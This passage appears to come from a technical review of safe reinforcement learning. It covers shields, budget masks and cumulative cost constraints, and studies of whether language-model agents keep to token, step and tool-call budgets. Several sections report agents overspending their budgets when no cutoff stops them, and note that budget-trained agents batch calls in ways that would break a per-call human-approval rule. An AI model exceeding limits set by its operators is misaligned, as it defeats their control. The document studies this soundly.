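Other shields plan ahead at every step and allow an action only if they can find later actions that lead to a known safe set. If no new plan works at the next step, the shield follows the rest of the previous plan. The insulin shield used by Mguni and colleagues also predicts low blood glucose several steps ahead, although it only needs to look one step ahead to check its budget.

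These guarantees require a model that covers everything the real system might do, including disturbances. Overestimating the disturbances will block some safe actions, but omitting some can allow a dangerous one. If the vehicle can decelerate at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop, so a shield that starts braking 10 metres from the wall will be too late to prevent a collision.

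### Dead ends that depend on the budget

With a cumulative budget, whether a state is a dead end depends on how much of the budget is left. In the three-state example, the route through B has a total cost of 1 + 5 = 6, and the route through C has a total cost of 1 + 1 = 2. An agent with a budget of 4 must avoid B, but with a budget of 7 it can take either route.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses this idea to extend reachability methods to cumulative budgets. Earlier methods calculated the worst violation an agent would face if it acted as safely as possible. The new method calculates the least total cost instead. Let Q(s, a) be the lowest expected cost of taking action a in state s and then finishing the episode. With a remaining budget of b, the agent may take any action for which Q(s, a) ≤ b.

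If nothing is random, subtracting each cost from b is enough to keep the total within the budget. Suppose instead that the only move from A costs 1 and leads to B or C with equal probability, and that finishing costs 5 more from B and 1 more from C. The expected total is 1 + (5 + 1)/2 = 4, so the move fits a budget of 4. But an agent that lands in B has only 3 units left and needs 5.

Brahmanage and Kumar replace the subtraction with a "soft" update. Without discounting, it is

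new b = V(s′) + b − Q(s, a)

where V(s′) is the least expected cost from the next state. In the example, the new budget is 5 in B and 1 in C, so the agent always has a permitted action. The expected total is still 4, but half the episodes cost 6. The guarantee therefore covers only the average, as in a CMDP.

It also requires the exact values of V and Q, which the method has to estimate from recorded episodes. If the estimate for B is too low, the policy may go there when its remaining budget is too small. In practice, the policy can still take forbidden actions, because the method only pairs each recorded action with budgets that cover its estimated Q and relies on the trained policy to stay close to these examples.

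On 38 benchmark tasks in three groups, the average cost was 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit. An existing method, CAPS, also averaged below the limit in all three groups. CAPS earned about as much reward in two groups but only a little over half as much in the third, simulated driving. Individual results varied widely. On one robot task, the cost averaged 79% of the limit with a standard deviation of 210%, which is possible only if some results were well above the limit.

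### Random and delayed costs

The action in the remaining-budget section costs 3 nine times out of ten and 8 otherwise. A worst-case mask permits it only if at least 8 units are left. If the action costs 3 each time, an agent that starts with 20 units can act five times and then has to stop with 5 units left. It leaves those units unused to guarantee that it stays within budget. The designer needs to know the largest possible cost but not how likely it is. If the designer assumes a maximum of 8 but the action can cost 12, the agent may exceed its budget by 4.

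Delayed costs require a larger reserve. If it takes two steps to learn what an action cost, the mask has to set aside 8 units for each action whose cost is still unknown. After two actions it has reserved 16 of the 20 units, and the 4 left are too few for a third. The agent has to wait until it learns the first action's cost. If no zero-cost action is available while it waits, the reserve must also cover the cost of waiting.

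A probabilistic mask allows actions that have a small chance of a breach, so the agent can keep less of its budget in reserve. If the mask allows a 10% chance per action, the agent in the example needs only 3 units left, so it can act a sixth time when it has 5. But these risks accumulate. An agent that keeps acting until the mask blocks the action will exceed the budget in 11% of episodes, or in 23% if the high cost actually occurs 20% of the time.

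A designer could limit the risk for a ten-step episode to 5% by allowing 0.5% per step. The mask would then have to hold the full 8 units again, because a 10% chance of a breach is far above that limit.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) bases the reserve on a cautious fallback policy. Before each action, the method adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the fallback. The agent may take the action if the sum is below the budget; otherwise, the fallback takes over. With a budget of 20 and an estimate of 8, the agent may act if the cost so far is 9 but not if it is 12. The method's theorem guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ, every training episode meets the safety constraint. The guarantee requires well-calibrated estimates of the model's uncertainty, because underestimating that uncertainty would make the reserve too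 small.

The shield in *ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) changes the policy's action probabilities until the expected cost fits a risk budget. With a budget of 2 and two actions that cost 1 and 5, it can allow the second with probability 25%, because 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. If no mixture of actions fits the budget, the shield chooses the action it estimates to be safest. The shield keeps no reserve for unlucky outcomes, so a single episode can exceed the budget. The safety bound also depends on the error in the learned cost estimates.

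The shield in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) keeps no reserve and blocks costly actions only after a budget has run out. With 1 unit left, it would still permit an action that costs 5, which would put the total 4 units over budget. The paper therefore reports how often episodes exceeded their budgets and does not claim that the shield prevents overruns.

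### Learning which actions are permitted

In some problems, nobody can list the permitted actions in advance. Reboul and colleagues give the example of civil engineering, where checking whether a design change meets the requirements may take extensive simulations. They study an agent that learns the mask by trying actions.

In their model, each attempt reveals the action's exact score, φ·u, where φ is a list of d known numbers that describe the state and action, and u holds the d unknown weights. The action is valid if the score is positive. Suppose d is 2, and the agent tries an action with φ = (1, 0) and another with φ = (0, 1). If the scores are −0.4 and 0.6, u must be (−0.4, 0.6). The agent can then work out that an action with φ = (1, 1) scores 0.2 and is valid, while one with φ = (2, 1) scores −0.2 and is invalid.

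An attempt provides new information only if its φ is not a combination of earlier ones. There can be at most d such attempts, and the agent can calculate the score of every other attempt. This is why the agent makes at most d mistakes, as mentioned earlier.

The bound depends on exact scores. If the agent learned only that the first action was invalid and the second valid, it couldn't classify (1, 1). Noise in the scores could also lead it to misclassify actions with true scores near zero. If validity is not a linear function of φ, the agent may become certain that an invalid action is valid, and the limit of d mistakes no longer applies.

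An invalid action ends the episode, so a mistake in an H-step episode loses at most H reward when each step earns at most 1. Reboul and colleagues' first algorithm plans as if untested actions were valid unless the evidence rules this out, and it loses at most dH in total. They also construct a problem in which every algorithm loses at least H(d−1)/4 on average, given enough episodes. For H = 10 and d = 16, the upper bound is 160 and the lower bound is 37.5.

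The second algorithm also takes into account when an action is tested. It adds a bonus for reaching an untested action, so the agent can collect reward from known actions first. A mistake on the last of ten steps loses at most 1 unit of reward instead of 10. In simulations on 1,000 random problems, both algorithms lost much less reward when they started from a known mask close to the correct one.

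Up to d mistakes may be acceptable if each one only wastes a simulation, but not if a single one can destroy a machine. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* gives a stronger guarantee, also for linear models, that its algorithm has no violations during training, with high probability. Its bound on lost reward includes the factor 1 + 1/τ, where τ is the safety threshold, so the bound becomes very weak when τ is close to zero.

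### A limit that moves with the budget

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, presents the Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS), which turns a cumulative budget into a new limit at every step:

limit = g × (remaining budget)/(remaining steps)

The factor g is at most 1, and it falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If the policy proposes an action with an estimated cost above the limit, the shield replaces it with a safer one.

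With g = 1, this is the even split of a budget described earlier, recalculated after every step. In the spending problem, the limit starts at 20/10 = 2. If an agent spends 1 unit in each of the first eight steps, it has 12 left, so the limit rises to 6 and the agent can make 5-unit purchases in the last two steps if those steps are busy. Its average reward is 8 + 2 × 2.4 = 12.8, and no policy can earn more under this rule. The best policy under the ordinary budget mask earns 21.8 because that mask permits large purchases early.

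A theorem in the paper shows that the total stays within the budget if the step limits add up to no more than the budget. This condition often fails, because the limit rises when the agent underspends. If the agent in the spending problem never spends anything, the ten limits add up to 58.6. The total still stays within the budget because the limit never exceeds what remains of it, so the induction proof for budget masks applies here too.

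Both arguments assume that the shield has access to each action's cost and always has a fallback within the limit. CPSS does not plan ahead to ensure one exists. In the three-state example with a budget of 4, the first limit is 4/2 = 2, so the shield permits the move to B. The agent then has 3 units left and faces an action that costs 5.

Small errors in the estimated costs do less harm, because the shield subtracts the actual cost after each step. Suppose actions cost 10% more than estimated and the agent always spends up to the limit. With a budget of 20 over ten steps, the total is 20.15. With a fixed limit of 2 per step, the total would be 22.

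Tomashevskiy tested CPSS on four simulated driving tasks with four levels of change in traffic conditions. The policy, a deep Q-network (DQN) that estimates the value of each action, was the same with and without the shield. The shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The costs measured closeness to other vehicles or the edge of the road, so a policy could stay within its budget and still crash.

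Some of the detailed results look unreliable. For the unshielded policy on the merging task, the appendix lists collision rates of 0.1231 and 0.1992 and minimum distances of 12.31 and 19.92 under the same conditions, with identical standard deviations. Matching digits in unrelated measurements suggest an error in the tables. The paper also doesn't compare CPSS with a fixed-limit shield or report total costs against the budget, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the moving limit.

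## Do language-model agents keep to token, step and tool-call budgets?

Nobody knows how many tokens a language model's next action will take until the model has written it, and one block of code can make any number of tool calls. This makes it hard to check in advance whether an action fits the remaining budget, as masking requires. Instead, developers usually have the harness, the program that runs the model and its tools, count what the agent uses and stop it at the limit. This cutoff keeps use within the budget but doesn't teach the agent to finish within it. Without a cutoff, untrained agents often exceed the budget, even when every message states how much is left. Training with a penalty for exceeding the budget makes this less common but has not eliminated it.

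### Putting the budget in the prompt

Lamb and colleagues studied this with the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 language models. Most of their experiments used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out everyday requests by writing Python code that controls simulated apps. The agent writes one block per turn and sees the result before writing the next. They also used BabyAI, a grid world described in text, where the agent sees only a small area in front of it and has to find or move objects.

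In AppWorld, the budget limited one of three resources: steps (one per block of code), API calls (requests from the code to an app) or generated tokens, including the model's reasoning. In BabyAI, it limited turns. Each combination of model, environment and resource had its own policy, which had to handle six different budgets. For the 9B model in AppWorld, these ranged from 10 to 29 steps, 10 to 29 API calls or 896 to 3,904 tokens. Lamb and colleagues set the budgets from the 1st to the 90th percentile of resource use by an agent trained only to succeed, so almost every run of that agent would have exceeded the tightest budget.

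The prompt states the total budget at the start, and after every turn the environment reports how much remains, or the size of the overrun once the agent has exceeded the budget. These messages are a text form of state augmentation. The prompt also gives advice for each type of budget. For a step budget, the advice is to put several API calls into one block, because a block counts as one step whatever it contains. Grouping calls doesn't reduce the number of API calls, so for an API-call budget the prompt advises against looking up the same documentation twice. For a token budget, the advice is to state how many tokens each turn will use and keep to that number.

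In AppWorld, the agent has to call a completion function to end a run. That call uses some of the budget, so the agent must keep a little in reserve.

Two measures describe the results. If C is what a run uses and B is its budget, they are

success within budget = P(task solved and C ≤ B)

natural compliance = P(C ≤ B), with no cutoff

An agent that gives up immediately always stays within budget but solves nothing. An agent that solves 60% of its tasks within budget and exceeds the budget on the rest scores 60% on both natural compliance and success within budget. If a harness will stop the agent at the limit, the operator mainly needs to know its success within budget. Without a cutoff, natural compliance also matters because it shows how often the agent would exceed the budget.

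### Scoring a run that goes over budget

All the agents were trained with a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each task and budget, it samples eight runs, scores them and subtracts the group's average from each run's score. Training then makes the tokens in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely. What an agent learns about budgets therefore depends on how an overspending run scores against the others in its group.

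Lamb and colleagues compared ten scores that depend on the budget. In the table, R is 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 otherwise, and c is the amount used as a fraction of the budget. If the run went over budget, the excess x is c − 1 and o is 1; otherwise both are 0. σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and Λ is a penalty weight that is adjusted during training. The last two columns apply each formula to a run that used 120% of its budget.

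| Method | Score | Task solved at 120% | Task failed at 120% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trunc | R, with the run stopped at the budget | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | R × (1 − o) | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | R × (1 − o) − o | −1 | −1 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, c/2) | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2x) | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Linear-Mag | R − ½ min(1, x) | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Rate | R − Λo | 1 − Λ | −Λ |
| Dual | R − ½ min(1, x) − Λo | 0.90 − Λ | −0.10 − Λ |

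Trunc scores the successful run at 0 because it would have stopped the run before the task was solved. Sigmoid scores it at 0.40 and Exp-Mag at 0.67. Λ can rise to 1 for Rate and 0.5 for Dual.

These numbers determine when an agent earns more reward by overspending. Suppose it can either give up at 100% of its budget or carry on to 120%, with probability p of solving the task. Under Linear-Mag, giving up earns 0 and carrying on earns p − 0.1 on average, so the agent should overspend whenever p is above 10%. The threshold is also 10% for Linear-Cost, because giving up at 100% of the budget already incurs a penalty of 0.5. It is about 20% for Sigmoid-Gate, and 60% for Dual when its price is at the maximum. Under Gate, giving up and carrying on earn the same. Under Gate-Neg, giving up is better whatever p is.

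Gate-Neg can also make an agent give up too early. Suppose an agent close to its limit has a 40% chance of finishing in time if it carries on and a 60% chance of overspending. Under Gate, carrying on is worth 0.4, so the agent should try. Under Gate-Neg, it is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so giving up is better. If a cutoff stops the deployed agent at its limit, carrying on cannot lead to overspending, so giving up loses a 40% chance of success for no benefit.

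### What the training achieved

The untrained models did badly even with loose budgets. With 36 steps, more than any budget used in training, the 9B model solved 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget and the 4B model 19%. With token budgets, the untrained 9B model complied in fewer than half of its runs across the range of budgets. Training only for task success improved compliance, but it remained weak even though that agent received the same budget messages as the others. The better budget-based scores improved both measures.

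To compare the methods, Lamb and colleagues took the highest success within budget that any of the ten achieved at each budget and measured how far the others fell short. They averaged the shortfalls over the budgets in each experiment and then over eight experiments, four for each model size:

| Method | Average shortfall (percentage points) | Budgets where it was within 2 points of the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
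| Dual | 2.92 | 38.8% |
| Gate | 3.33 | 39.8% |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 39.3% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 36.9% |
| Sigmoid | 4.31 | 39.2% |
| Exp-Mag | 4.32 | 22.9% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 26.0% |
| Rate | 7.46 | 26.0% |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 20.5% |
| Linear-Mag | 14.01 | 6.5% |

Sigmoid-Gate was the sole best method at 20.1% of budgets, more than any other method. Gate-Neg generally had the highest natural compliance, as its formula suggests, and its 6-point shortfall is consistent with agents giving up too early. No method complied perfectly at every budget in every experiment.

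The order at the top of the table could easily change with more training runs, because most results come from a single random seed. In one setting, Lamb and colleagues trained Sigmoid-Gate and Linear-Mag with two more seeds each. The three Linear-Mag agents differed by about 10 points at intermediate budgets, and the Sigmoid-Gate agents by a few points. The difference of 0.4 between Dual and Gate therefore means little. The gap between Sigmoid-Gate and Linear-Mag is better established, since Sigmoid-Gate generally stayed ahead at tight and intermediate budgets with every seed.

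When agents trained with Gate and Gate-Neg exceeded their budgets, their overruns were comparatively small. This was less predictable from the formulas, which treat a run at 101% of its budget exactly like one at 200%, so an agent that has gone slightly over has no further reason to stop. Learning to finish within budget apparently also kept most overruns small.

The trained agents also adjusted their behaviour to the budget. The 9B agents generally used more steps and tokens when their budgets were larger, especially on hard tasks. Their use of API calls depended mostly on the difficulty of the task and changed little with the budget. In one BabyAI run with a budget of seven turns, the agent put seven moves into a single turn and finished in four turns.

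These abilities carried over to step and API-call budgets between and beyond the ones used in training. Without further training, they also carried over to 417 harder AppWorld tasks, some involving unfamiliar apps, and to ASTRA, a separate benchmark of 3,116 personal-assistant scenarios. In the ASTRA tests, the agents still controlled the apps by writing Python, so only the tasks and tools were new.

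All this evidence comes from one model family in simulated environments, and each policy managed only one resource. Lamb and colleagues did not test the parts of the prompt separately, so their results don't show how much the advice about saving steps or tokens contributed. They conclude that a strict budget still requires a cutoff.

### Why let a training run go over budget?

Trunc trains the agent with the same cutoff that will enforce the budget in use, but it fell 7.56 points short, compared with 3.33 for Gate. Both methods score a run 1 if it succeeds within budget and 0 otherwise, but they differ in how much of each run the agent learns from.

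Suppose one of the eight runs in a group succeeds in time and the other seven reach the limit without finishing. The average score is 0.125, so the successful run gets +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. Under Gate, the seven runs continue past the limit, and the negative score makes everything in them less likely, including what the agent did after its budget ran out. Under Trunc, the harness stops each run at the limit, much as a mask prevents an agent from trying forbidden actions, so there is nothing after that point to learn from. Every training run therefore complies, whether or not the agent has learned to stop by itself.

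The reason this improves success within budget is less obvious, because that measure ignores everything an agent does after the limit. The habits that lengthen a run, such as rechecking results or making one call at a time, are probably much the same before and after the limit, so discouraging them late also discourages them early. Lamb and colleagues did not test this explanation. They point out that Trunc generates fewer tokens and therefore trains faster, so a comparison with equal computing time might narrow the gap.

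Both methods have a weakness when the budget is very tight. If none of the eight runs succeeds within the budget, they all score 0 and the agent learns nothing from them. Sigmoid-Gate still gives 0.80 to a run that solves the task using 120% of the budget and −0.20 to one that uses the same amount and fails, so the agent can learn to solve the task first and to use less of the budget later.

The same reasoning explains why Dual has two penalties. When all eight runs go over budget, the fixed penalty Λ lowers every score equally, so it cancels out when training subtracts the average. The penalty on the excess still separates a run at 120% of budget, which loses 0.1, from one at 180%, which loses 0.4. When only some runs go over, the fixed penalty separates them from the rest, however small the overrun. Rate uses only the fixed penalty and Linear-Mag only the penalty on the excess, and both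 fell much further short than Dual.

### A separate constraint for each budget

Rate and Dual set their penalty weights by Lagrangian training, with a limit on how often the agent exceeds its budget. If one limit covered all the budgets together, an agent could exceed tight budgets often and make up for it by staying within loose ones. With six equally common budgets and a pooled limit of 5%, it could exceed the tightest budget in 30% of the runs with that budget and still meet the limit, as long as it never exceeded the other five.

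In the spending problem, for example, the policy that spends 1 unit in quiet steps and 5 in busy ones exceeds a budget of 14 in 62% of episodes and a budget of 26 in 3%. The average of 33% understates how often a user with the smaller budget would go over it.

Lamb and colleagues therefore require, for every training budget b,

P(C > b when the budget is b) ≤ 0.05

Dual keeps a separate penalty weight for each budget. For the 9B model, each update changes the weight by 0.06 times the difference between the measured share of runs that exceed the budget and 0.05. If 45% of runs exceed a budget, its weight rises by 0.024 per update and reaches the maximum of 0.5 after 21 updates. If no runs exceed it, the weight falls by only 0.003 per update, so returning from the maximum to zero would take 167 updates, and training lasts for 120. Frequent overruns early in training can keep the weight high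 until the end.

The constraint doesn't guarantee that the agent goes over budget on at most 5% of tasks, because the penalty for doing so can't rise above a maximum. Lamb and colleagues chose that maximum so that a success over budget never scores below a failure within budget. Each constraint also averages over tasks, so an agent could go over budget on all of the hardest 5% of tasks and still meet it.

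### Controlling the length of one response

Most earlier work on budgets for language models dealt with a single response, usually the solution to a maths problem. In that setting, the model doesn't have to divide its budget between turns or wait for tool results, but similar difficulties appear.

The simplest approach is a penalty near a fixed maximum length. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training reasoning models, applies no penalty until the response comes within a set distance of the maximum, then raises it linearly to 1 at the maximum. If the maximum is 10,000 tokens and the penalty starts at 8,000, a response of 9,000 tokens has a penalty of 0.5. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1, so a correct answer at the maximum length still scores 0, more than a short wrong answer.

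Linear-Mag is Lamb and colleagues' adaptation of this penalty. Their penalty starts when the agent reaches the budget and grows until it has used twice that amount. Small overruns therefore incur only a small penalty, which may partly explain Linear-Mag's weak results. The original penalty starts before the limit, so these results don't show that the original works badly for its intended purpose.

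Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to answer correctly while meeting a length that the user states in the prompt. They drew the target lengths at random from 100 to 4,000 tokens, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). The L1-Exact version rewards the model for matching the target, while L1-Max treats the target as a maximum. The HyperCLOVA team trained its own model with both rewards, using L1-Exact for about 300 steps to teach length control and then L1-Max for about 100 steps to shorten answers where possible. Its targets went up to 16,384 tokens.

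An average budget lets hard questions take longer than easy ones. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, treat length as the cost in a CMDP and adjust a multiplier during training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepScaleR, with a budget of 2,000 tokens and compared it with versions trained by the two L1 methods:

| Model | Tokens per answer, MATH | Tokens per answer, AIME 2024 | Tokens per answer, average of four tests | Correct answers, average of four tests |
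| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3,019 | 8,140 | 5,176 | 51.1% |
| L1-Exact | 3,734 | 4,138 | 3,904 | 44.6% |
| L1-Max | 1,912 | 2,979 | 2,231 | 45.4% |
| LACONIC, budget of 2,000 | 1,556 | 3,976 | 2,462 | 50.3% |

L1-Exact used almost as many tokens on MATH as on AIME, which is much harder. It made the MATH answers longer than the original model's and halved the AIME ones. LACONIC shortened both and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, but its average was still 23% over the budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the average was 1,643, or 64% over. The average stayed close to the budget during training. The excess in the tests probably comes from the harder questions and from the maximum length, which was about 4,000 tokens in training and 32,000 in the tests, so a very long answer could raise the test average much more.

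LACONIC penalizes only tokens over the budget. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues penalized every token instead, the answers became extremely short and useless early in training. The researchers also limit the multiplier so that a long correct answer never scores below a short wrong one, as Lamb and colleagues do for Dual.

These averages don't show how many individual answers exceeded the budget. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the share that stayed within it, which is the single-response version of natural compliance. The method inserts a special token after each eighth of the budget to show the model how much is left. Training starts with worked examples containing these tokens, moves to reinforcement learning with budgets that shrink from 6,000 tokens to 2,000, and ends with a stage that mixes the budgets.

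In the reward, a correct answer is worth 0.7, the right format 0.15 and a suitable length up to 0.15. The length part is

0.15 × max(0, 1 − γ × (fractional distance from the budget)²)

where γ is 1 for answers under the budget and 16 for answers over it. An answer at 80% of the budget gets 0.144, one at 120% gets 0.054, and one at 125% or more gets nothing. A correct answer at 120% still earns 0.904 in total, compared with 0.30 for a wrong one of exactly the right length.

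On 500 maths problems, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model finished within a budget of 2,000 tokens 79.8% of the time, so about 100 answers would have gone over. With budgets of 4,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, it finished within the limit 95.4%, 95.0% and 97.2% of the time. Before the final training stage, it had kept to the 2,000-token budget 86.8% of the time, which suggests that training on several budgets at once made the tightest one harder to keep to. In the accuracy tests, a cutoff stopped the reasoning at the limit and allowed 50 more tokens for an answer. Under this cutoff, the model answered 81.6% of the problems correctly with a budget of 2,000 tokens and 87.4% with 10,000.

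### Telling a search agent what it has left

Agents can also fail by using too little of their budget. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents separate budgets for searches and page visits, with no extra training. Their baseline agent used ReAct, a standard design in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, increasing both budgets from 10 to 100 raised accuracy only from 10.3% to 12.6%. The agent made an average of 14 searches of a possible 100. It stopped because it judged that it had an answer or was stuck, and it had no information about how much budget remained.

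They then added a Budget Tracker, which shows the agent how much of each budget it has used and has left after every tool response, and includes advice on how to search at different budget levels. With a budget of 10, accuracy rose to 12.8%, slightly higher than the ordinary agent's with 100, and the average cost per question was 6.8 cents instead of 9.9. With budgets of 100, the tracker raised accuracy for all three models on all three sets of questions, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but improvements in all nine comparisons are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

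A more elaborate system, BATS, also plans its searches and checks its answers according to the remaining budget. It reached 24.6% accuracy on BrowseComp with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of this gain came from using more of the budget, because BATS starts new attempts until a budget runs out and then picks the best answer. Accuracy was 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check.

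The harness stopped these agents when any budget ran out, so the experiment measures how well agents use an enforced budget, not whether they would keep to it themselves. Its results also don't contradict those of Lamb and colleagues, whose much smaller untrained models did badly even when shown their remaining budgets. The two studies used different models and tasks, and the failures differed too, with the search agents tending to stop too soon and the Qwen models to carry on too long.

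To use its remaining budget well, an agent also has to estimate how much the rest of the task will take. *BAGEN* (2026) tests this by showing a model a partly completed run, with the tokens used in each turn, and asking it to estimate a range for what is still needed. Reinforcement learning alone failed to teach models to do this. They learned to answer every time that the task was impossible within the budget, and needed training on example answers before reinforcement learning.

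Tool budgets are harder to plan when calls have different prices. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers agents that buy tool calls from a changing marketplace under a hard limit on total spending. If prices are known in advance, the harness can apply a budget mask.

### A cap on each turn

Each budget in Lamb and colleagues' study covers a whole episode, so an agent with a budget of 3,904 tokens could use 3,000 of them in one turn and still comply.

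Training for an episode budget can increase the number of calls an agent makes per step. With a budget of 10 steps, the 9B agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual made about 1.9 API calls per step in the runs that finished within budget. With 32 steps, they made 1.5 to 1.6, and the agent trained only for success made about one at every budget. Batching calls is a sensible way to save steps, and the prompt recommends it. But if the operator also allowed only one call per step, so that a person could approve each call before the next, the agents trained for the budget would break that rule more often than the agent trained only for success.

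A harness can enforce a cap on the tokens in one turn by ending the generation, as with the max_tokens setting described at the start, but the agent may continue the same work in the next turn. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports this on a task with several sub-problems, each with its own turn and token budget. When the agent ran out of tokens before answering, it sometimes continued the unfinished sub-problem in later turns. The remedy was to end the reasoning 50 tokens before each turn's limit, which left room for an answer.

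The size of the cap also affects accuracy. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides a model's reasoning on maths questions into steps, each with a fixed token allowance. The model answered more questions correctly with 256 tokens per step than with 128 or 512. These were steps within one answer, with no tool calls between them, so the best cap for an agent's turns could be quite different.

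None of these studies reports how often an agent stays under a per-turn cap when nothing enforces it. Lamb and colleagues came closest. In their token prompt, they asked the agent to announce a token limit for each turn and keep to it, but they report only whether agents met the total budget. Comparing each announced limit with the tokens the agent then used would give a first measurement of per-turn compliance without enforcement, although the agent would be setting its own limit.
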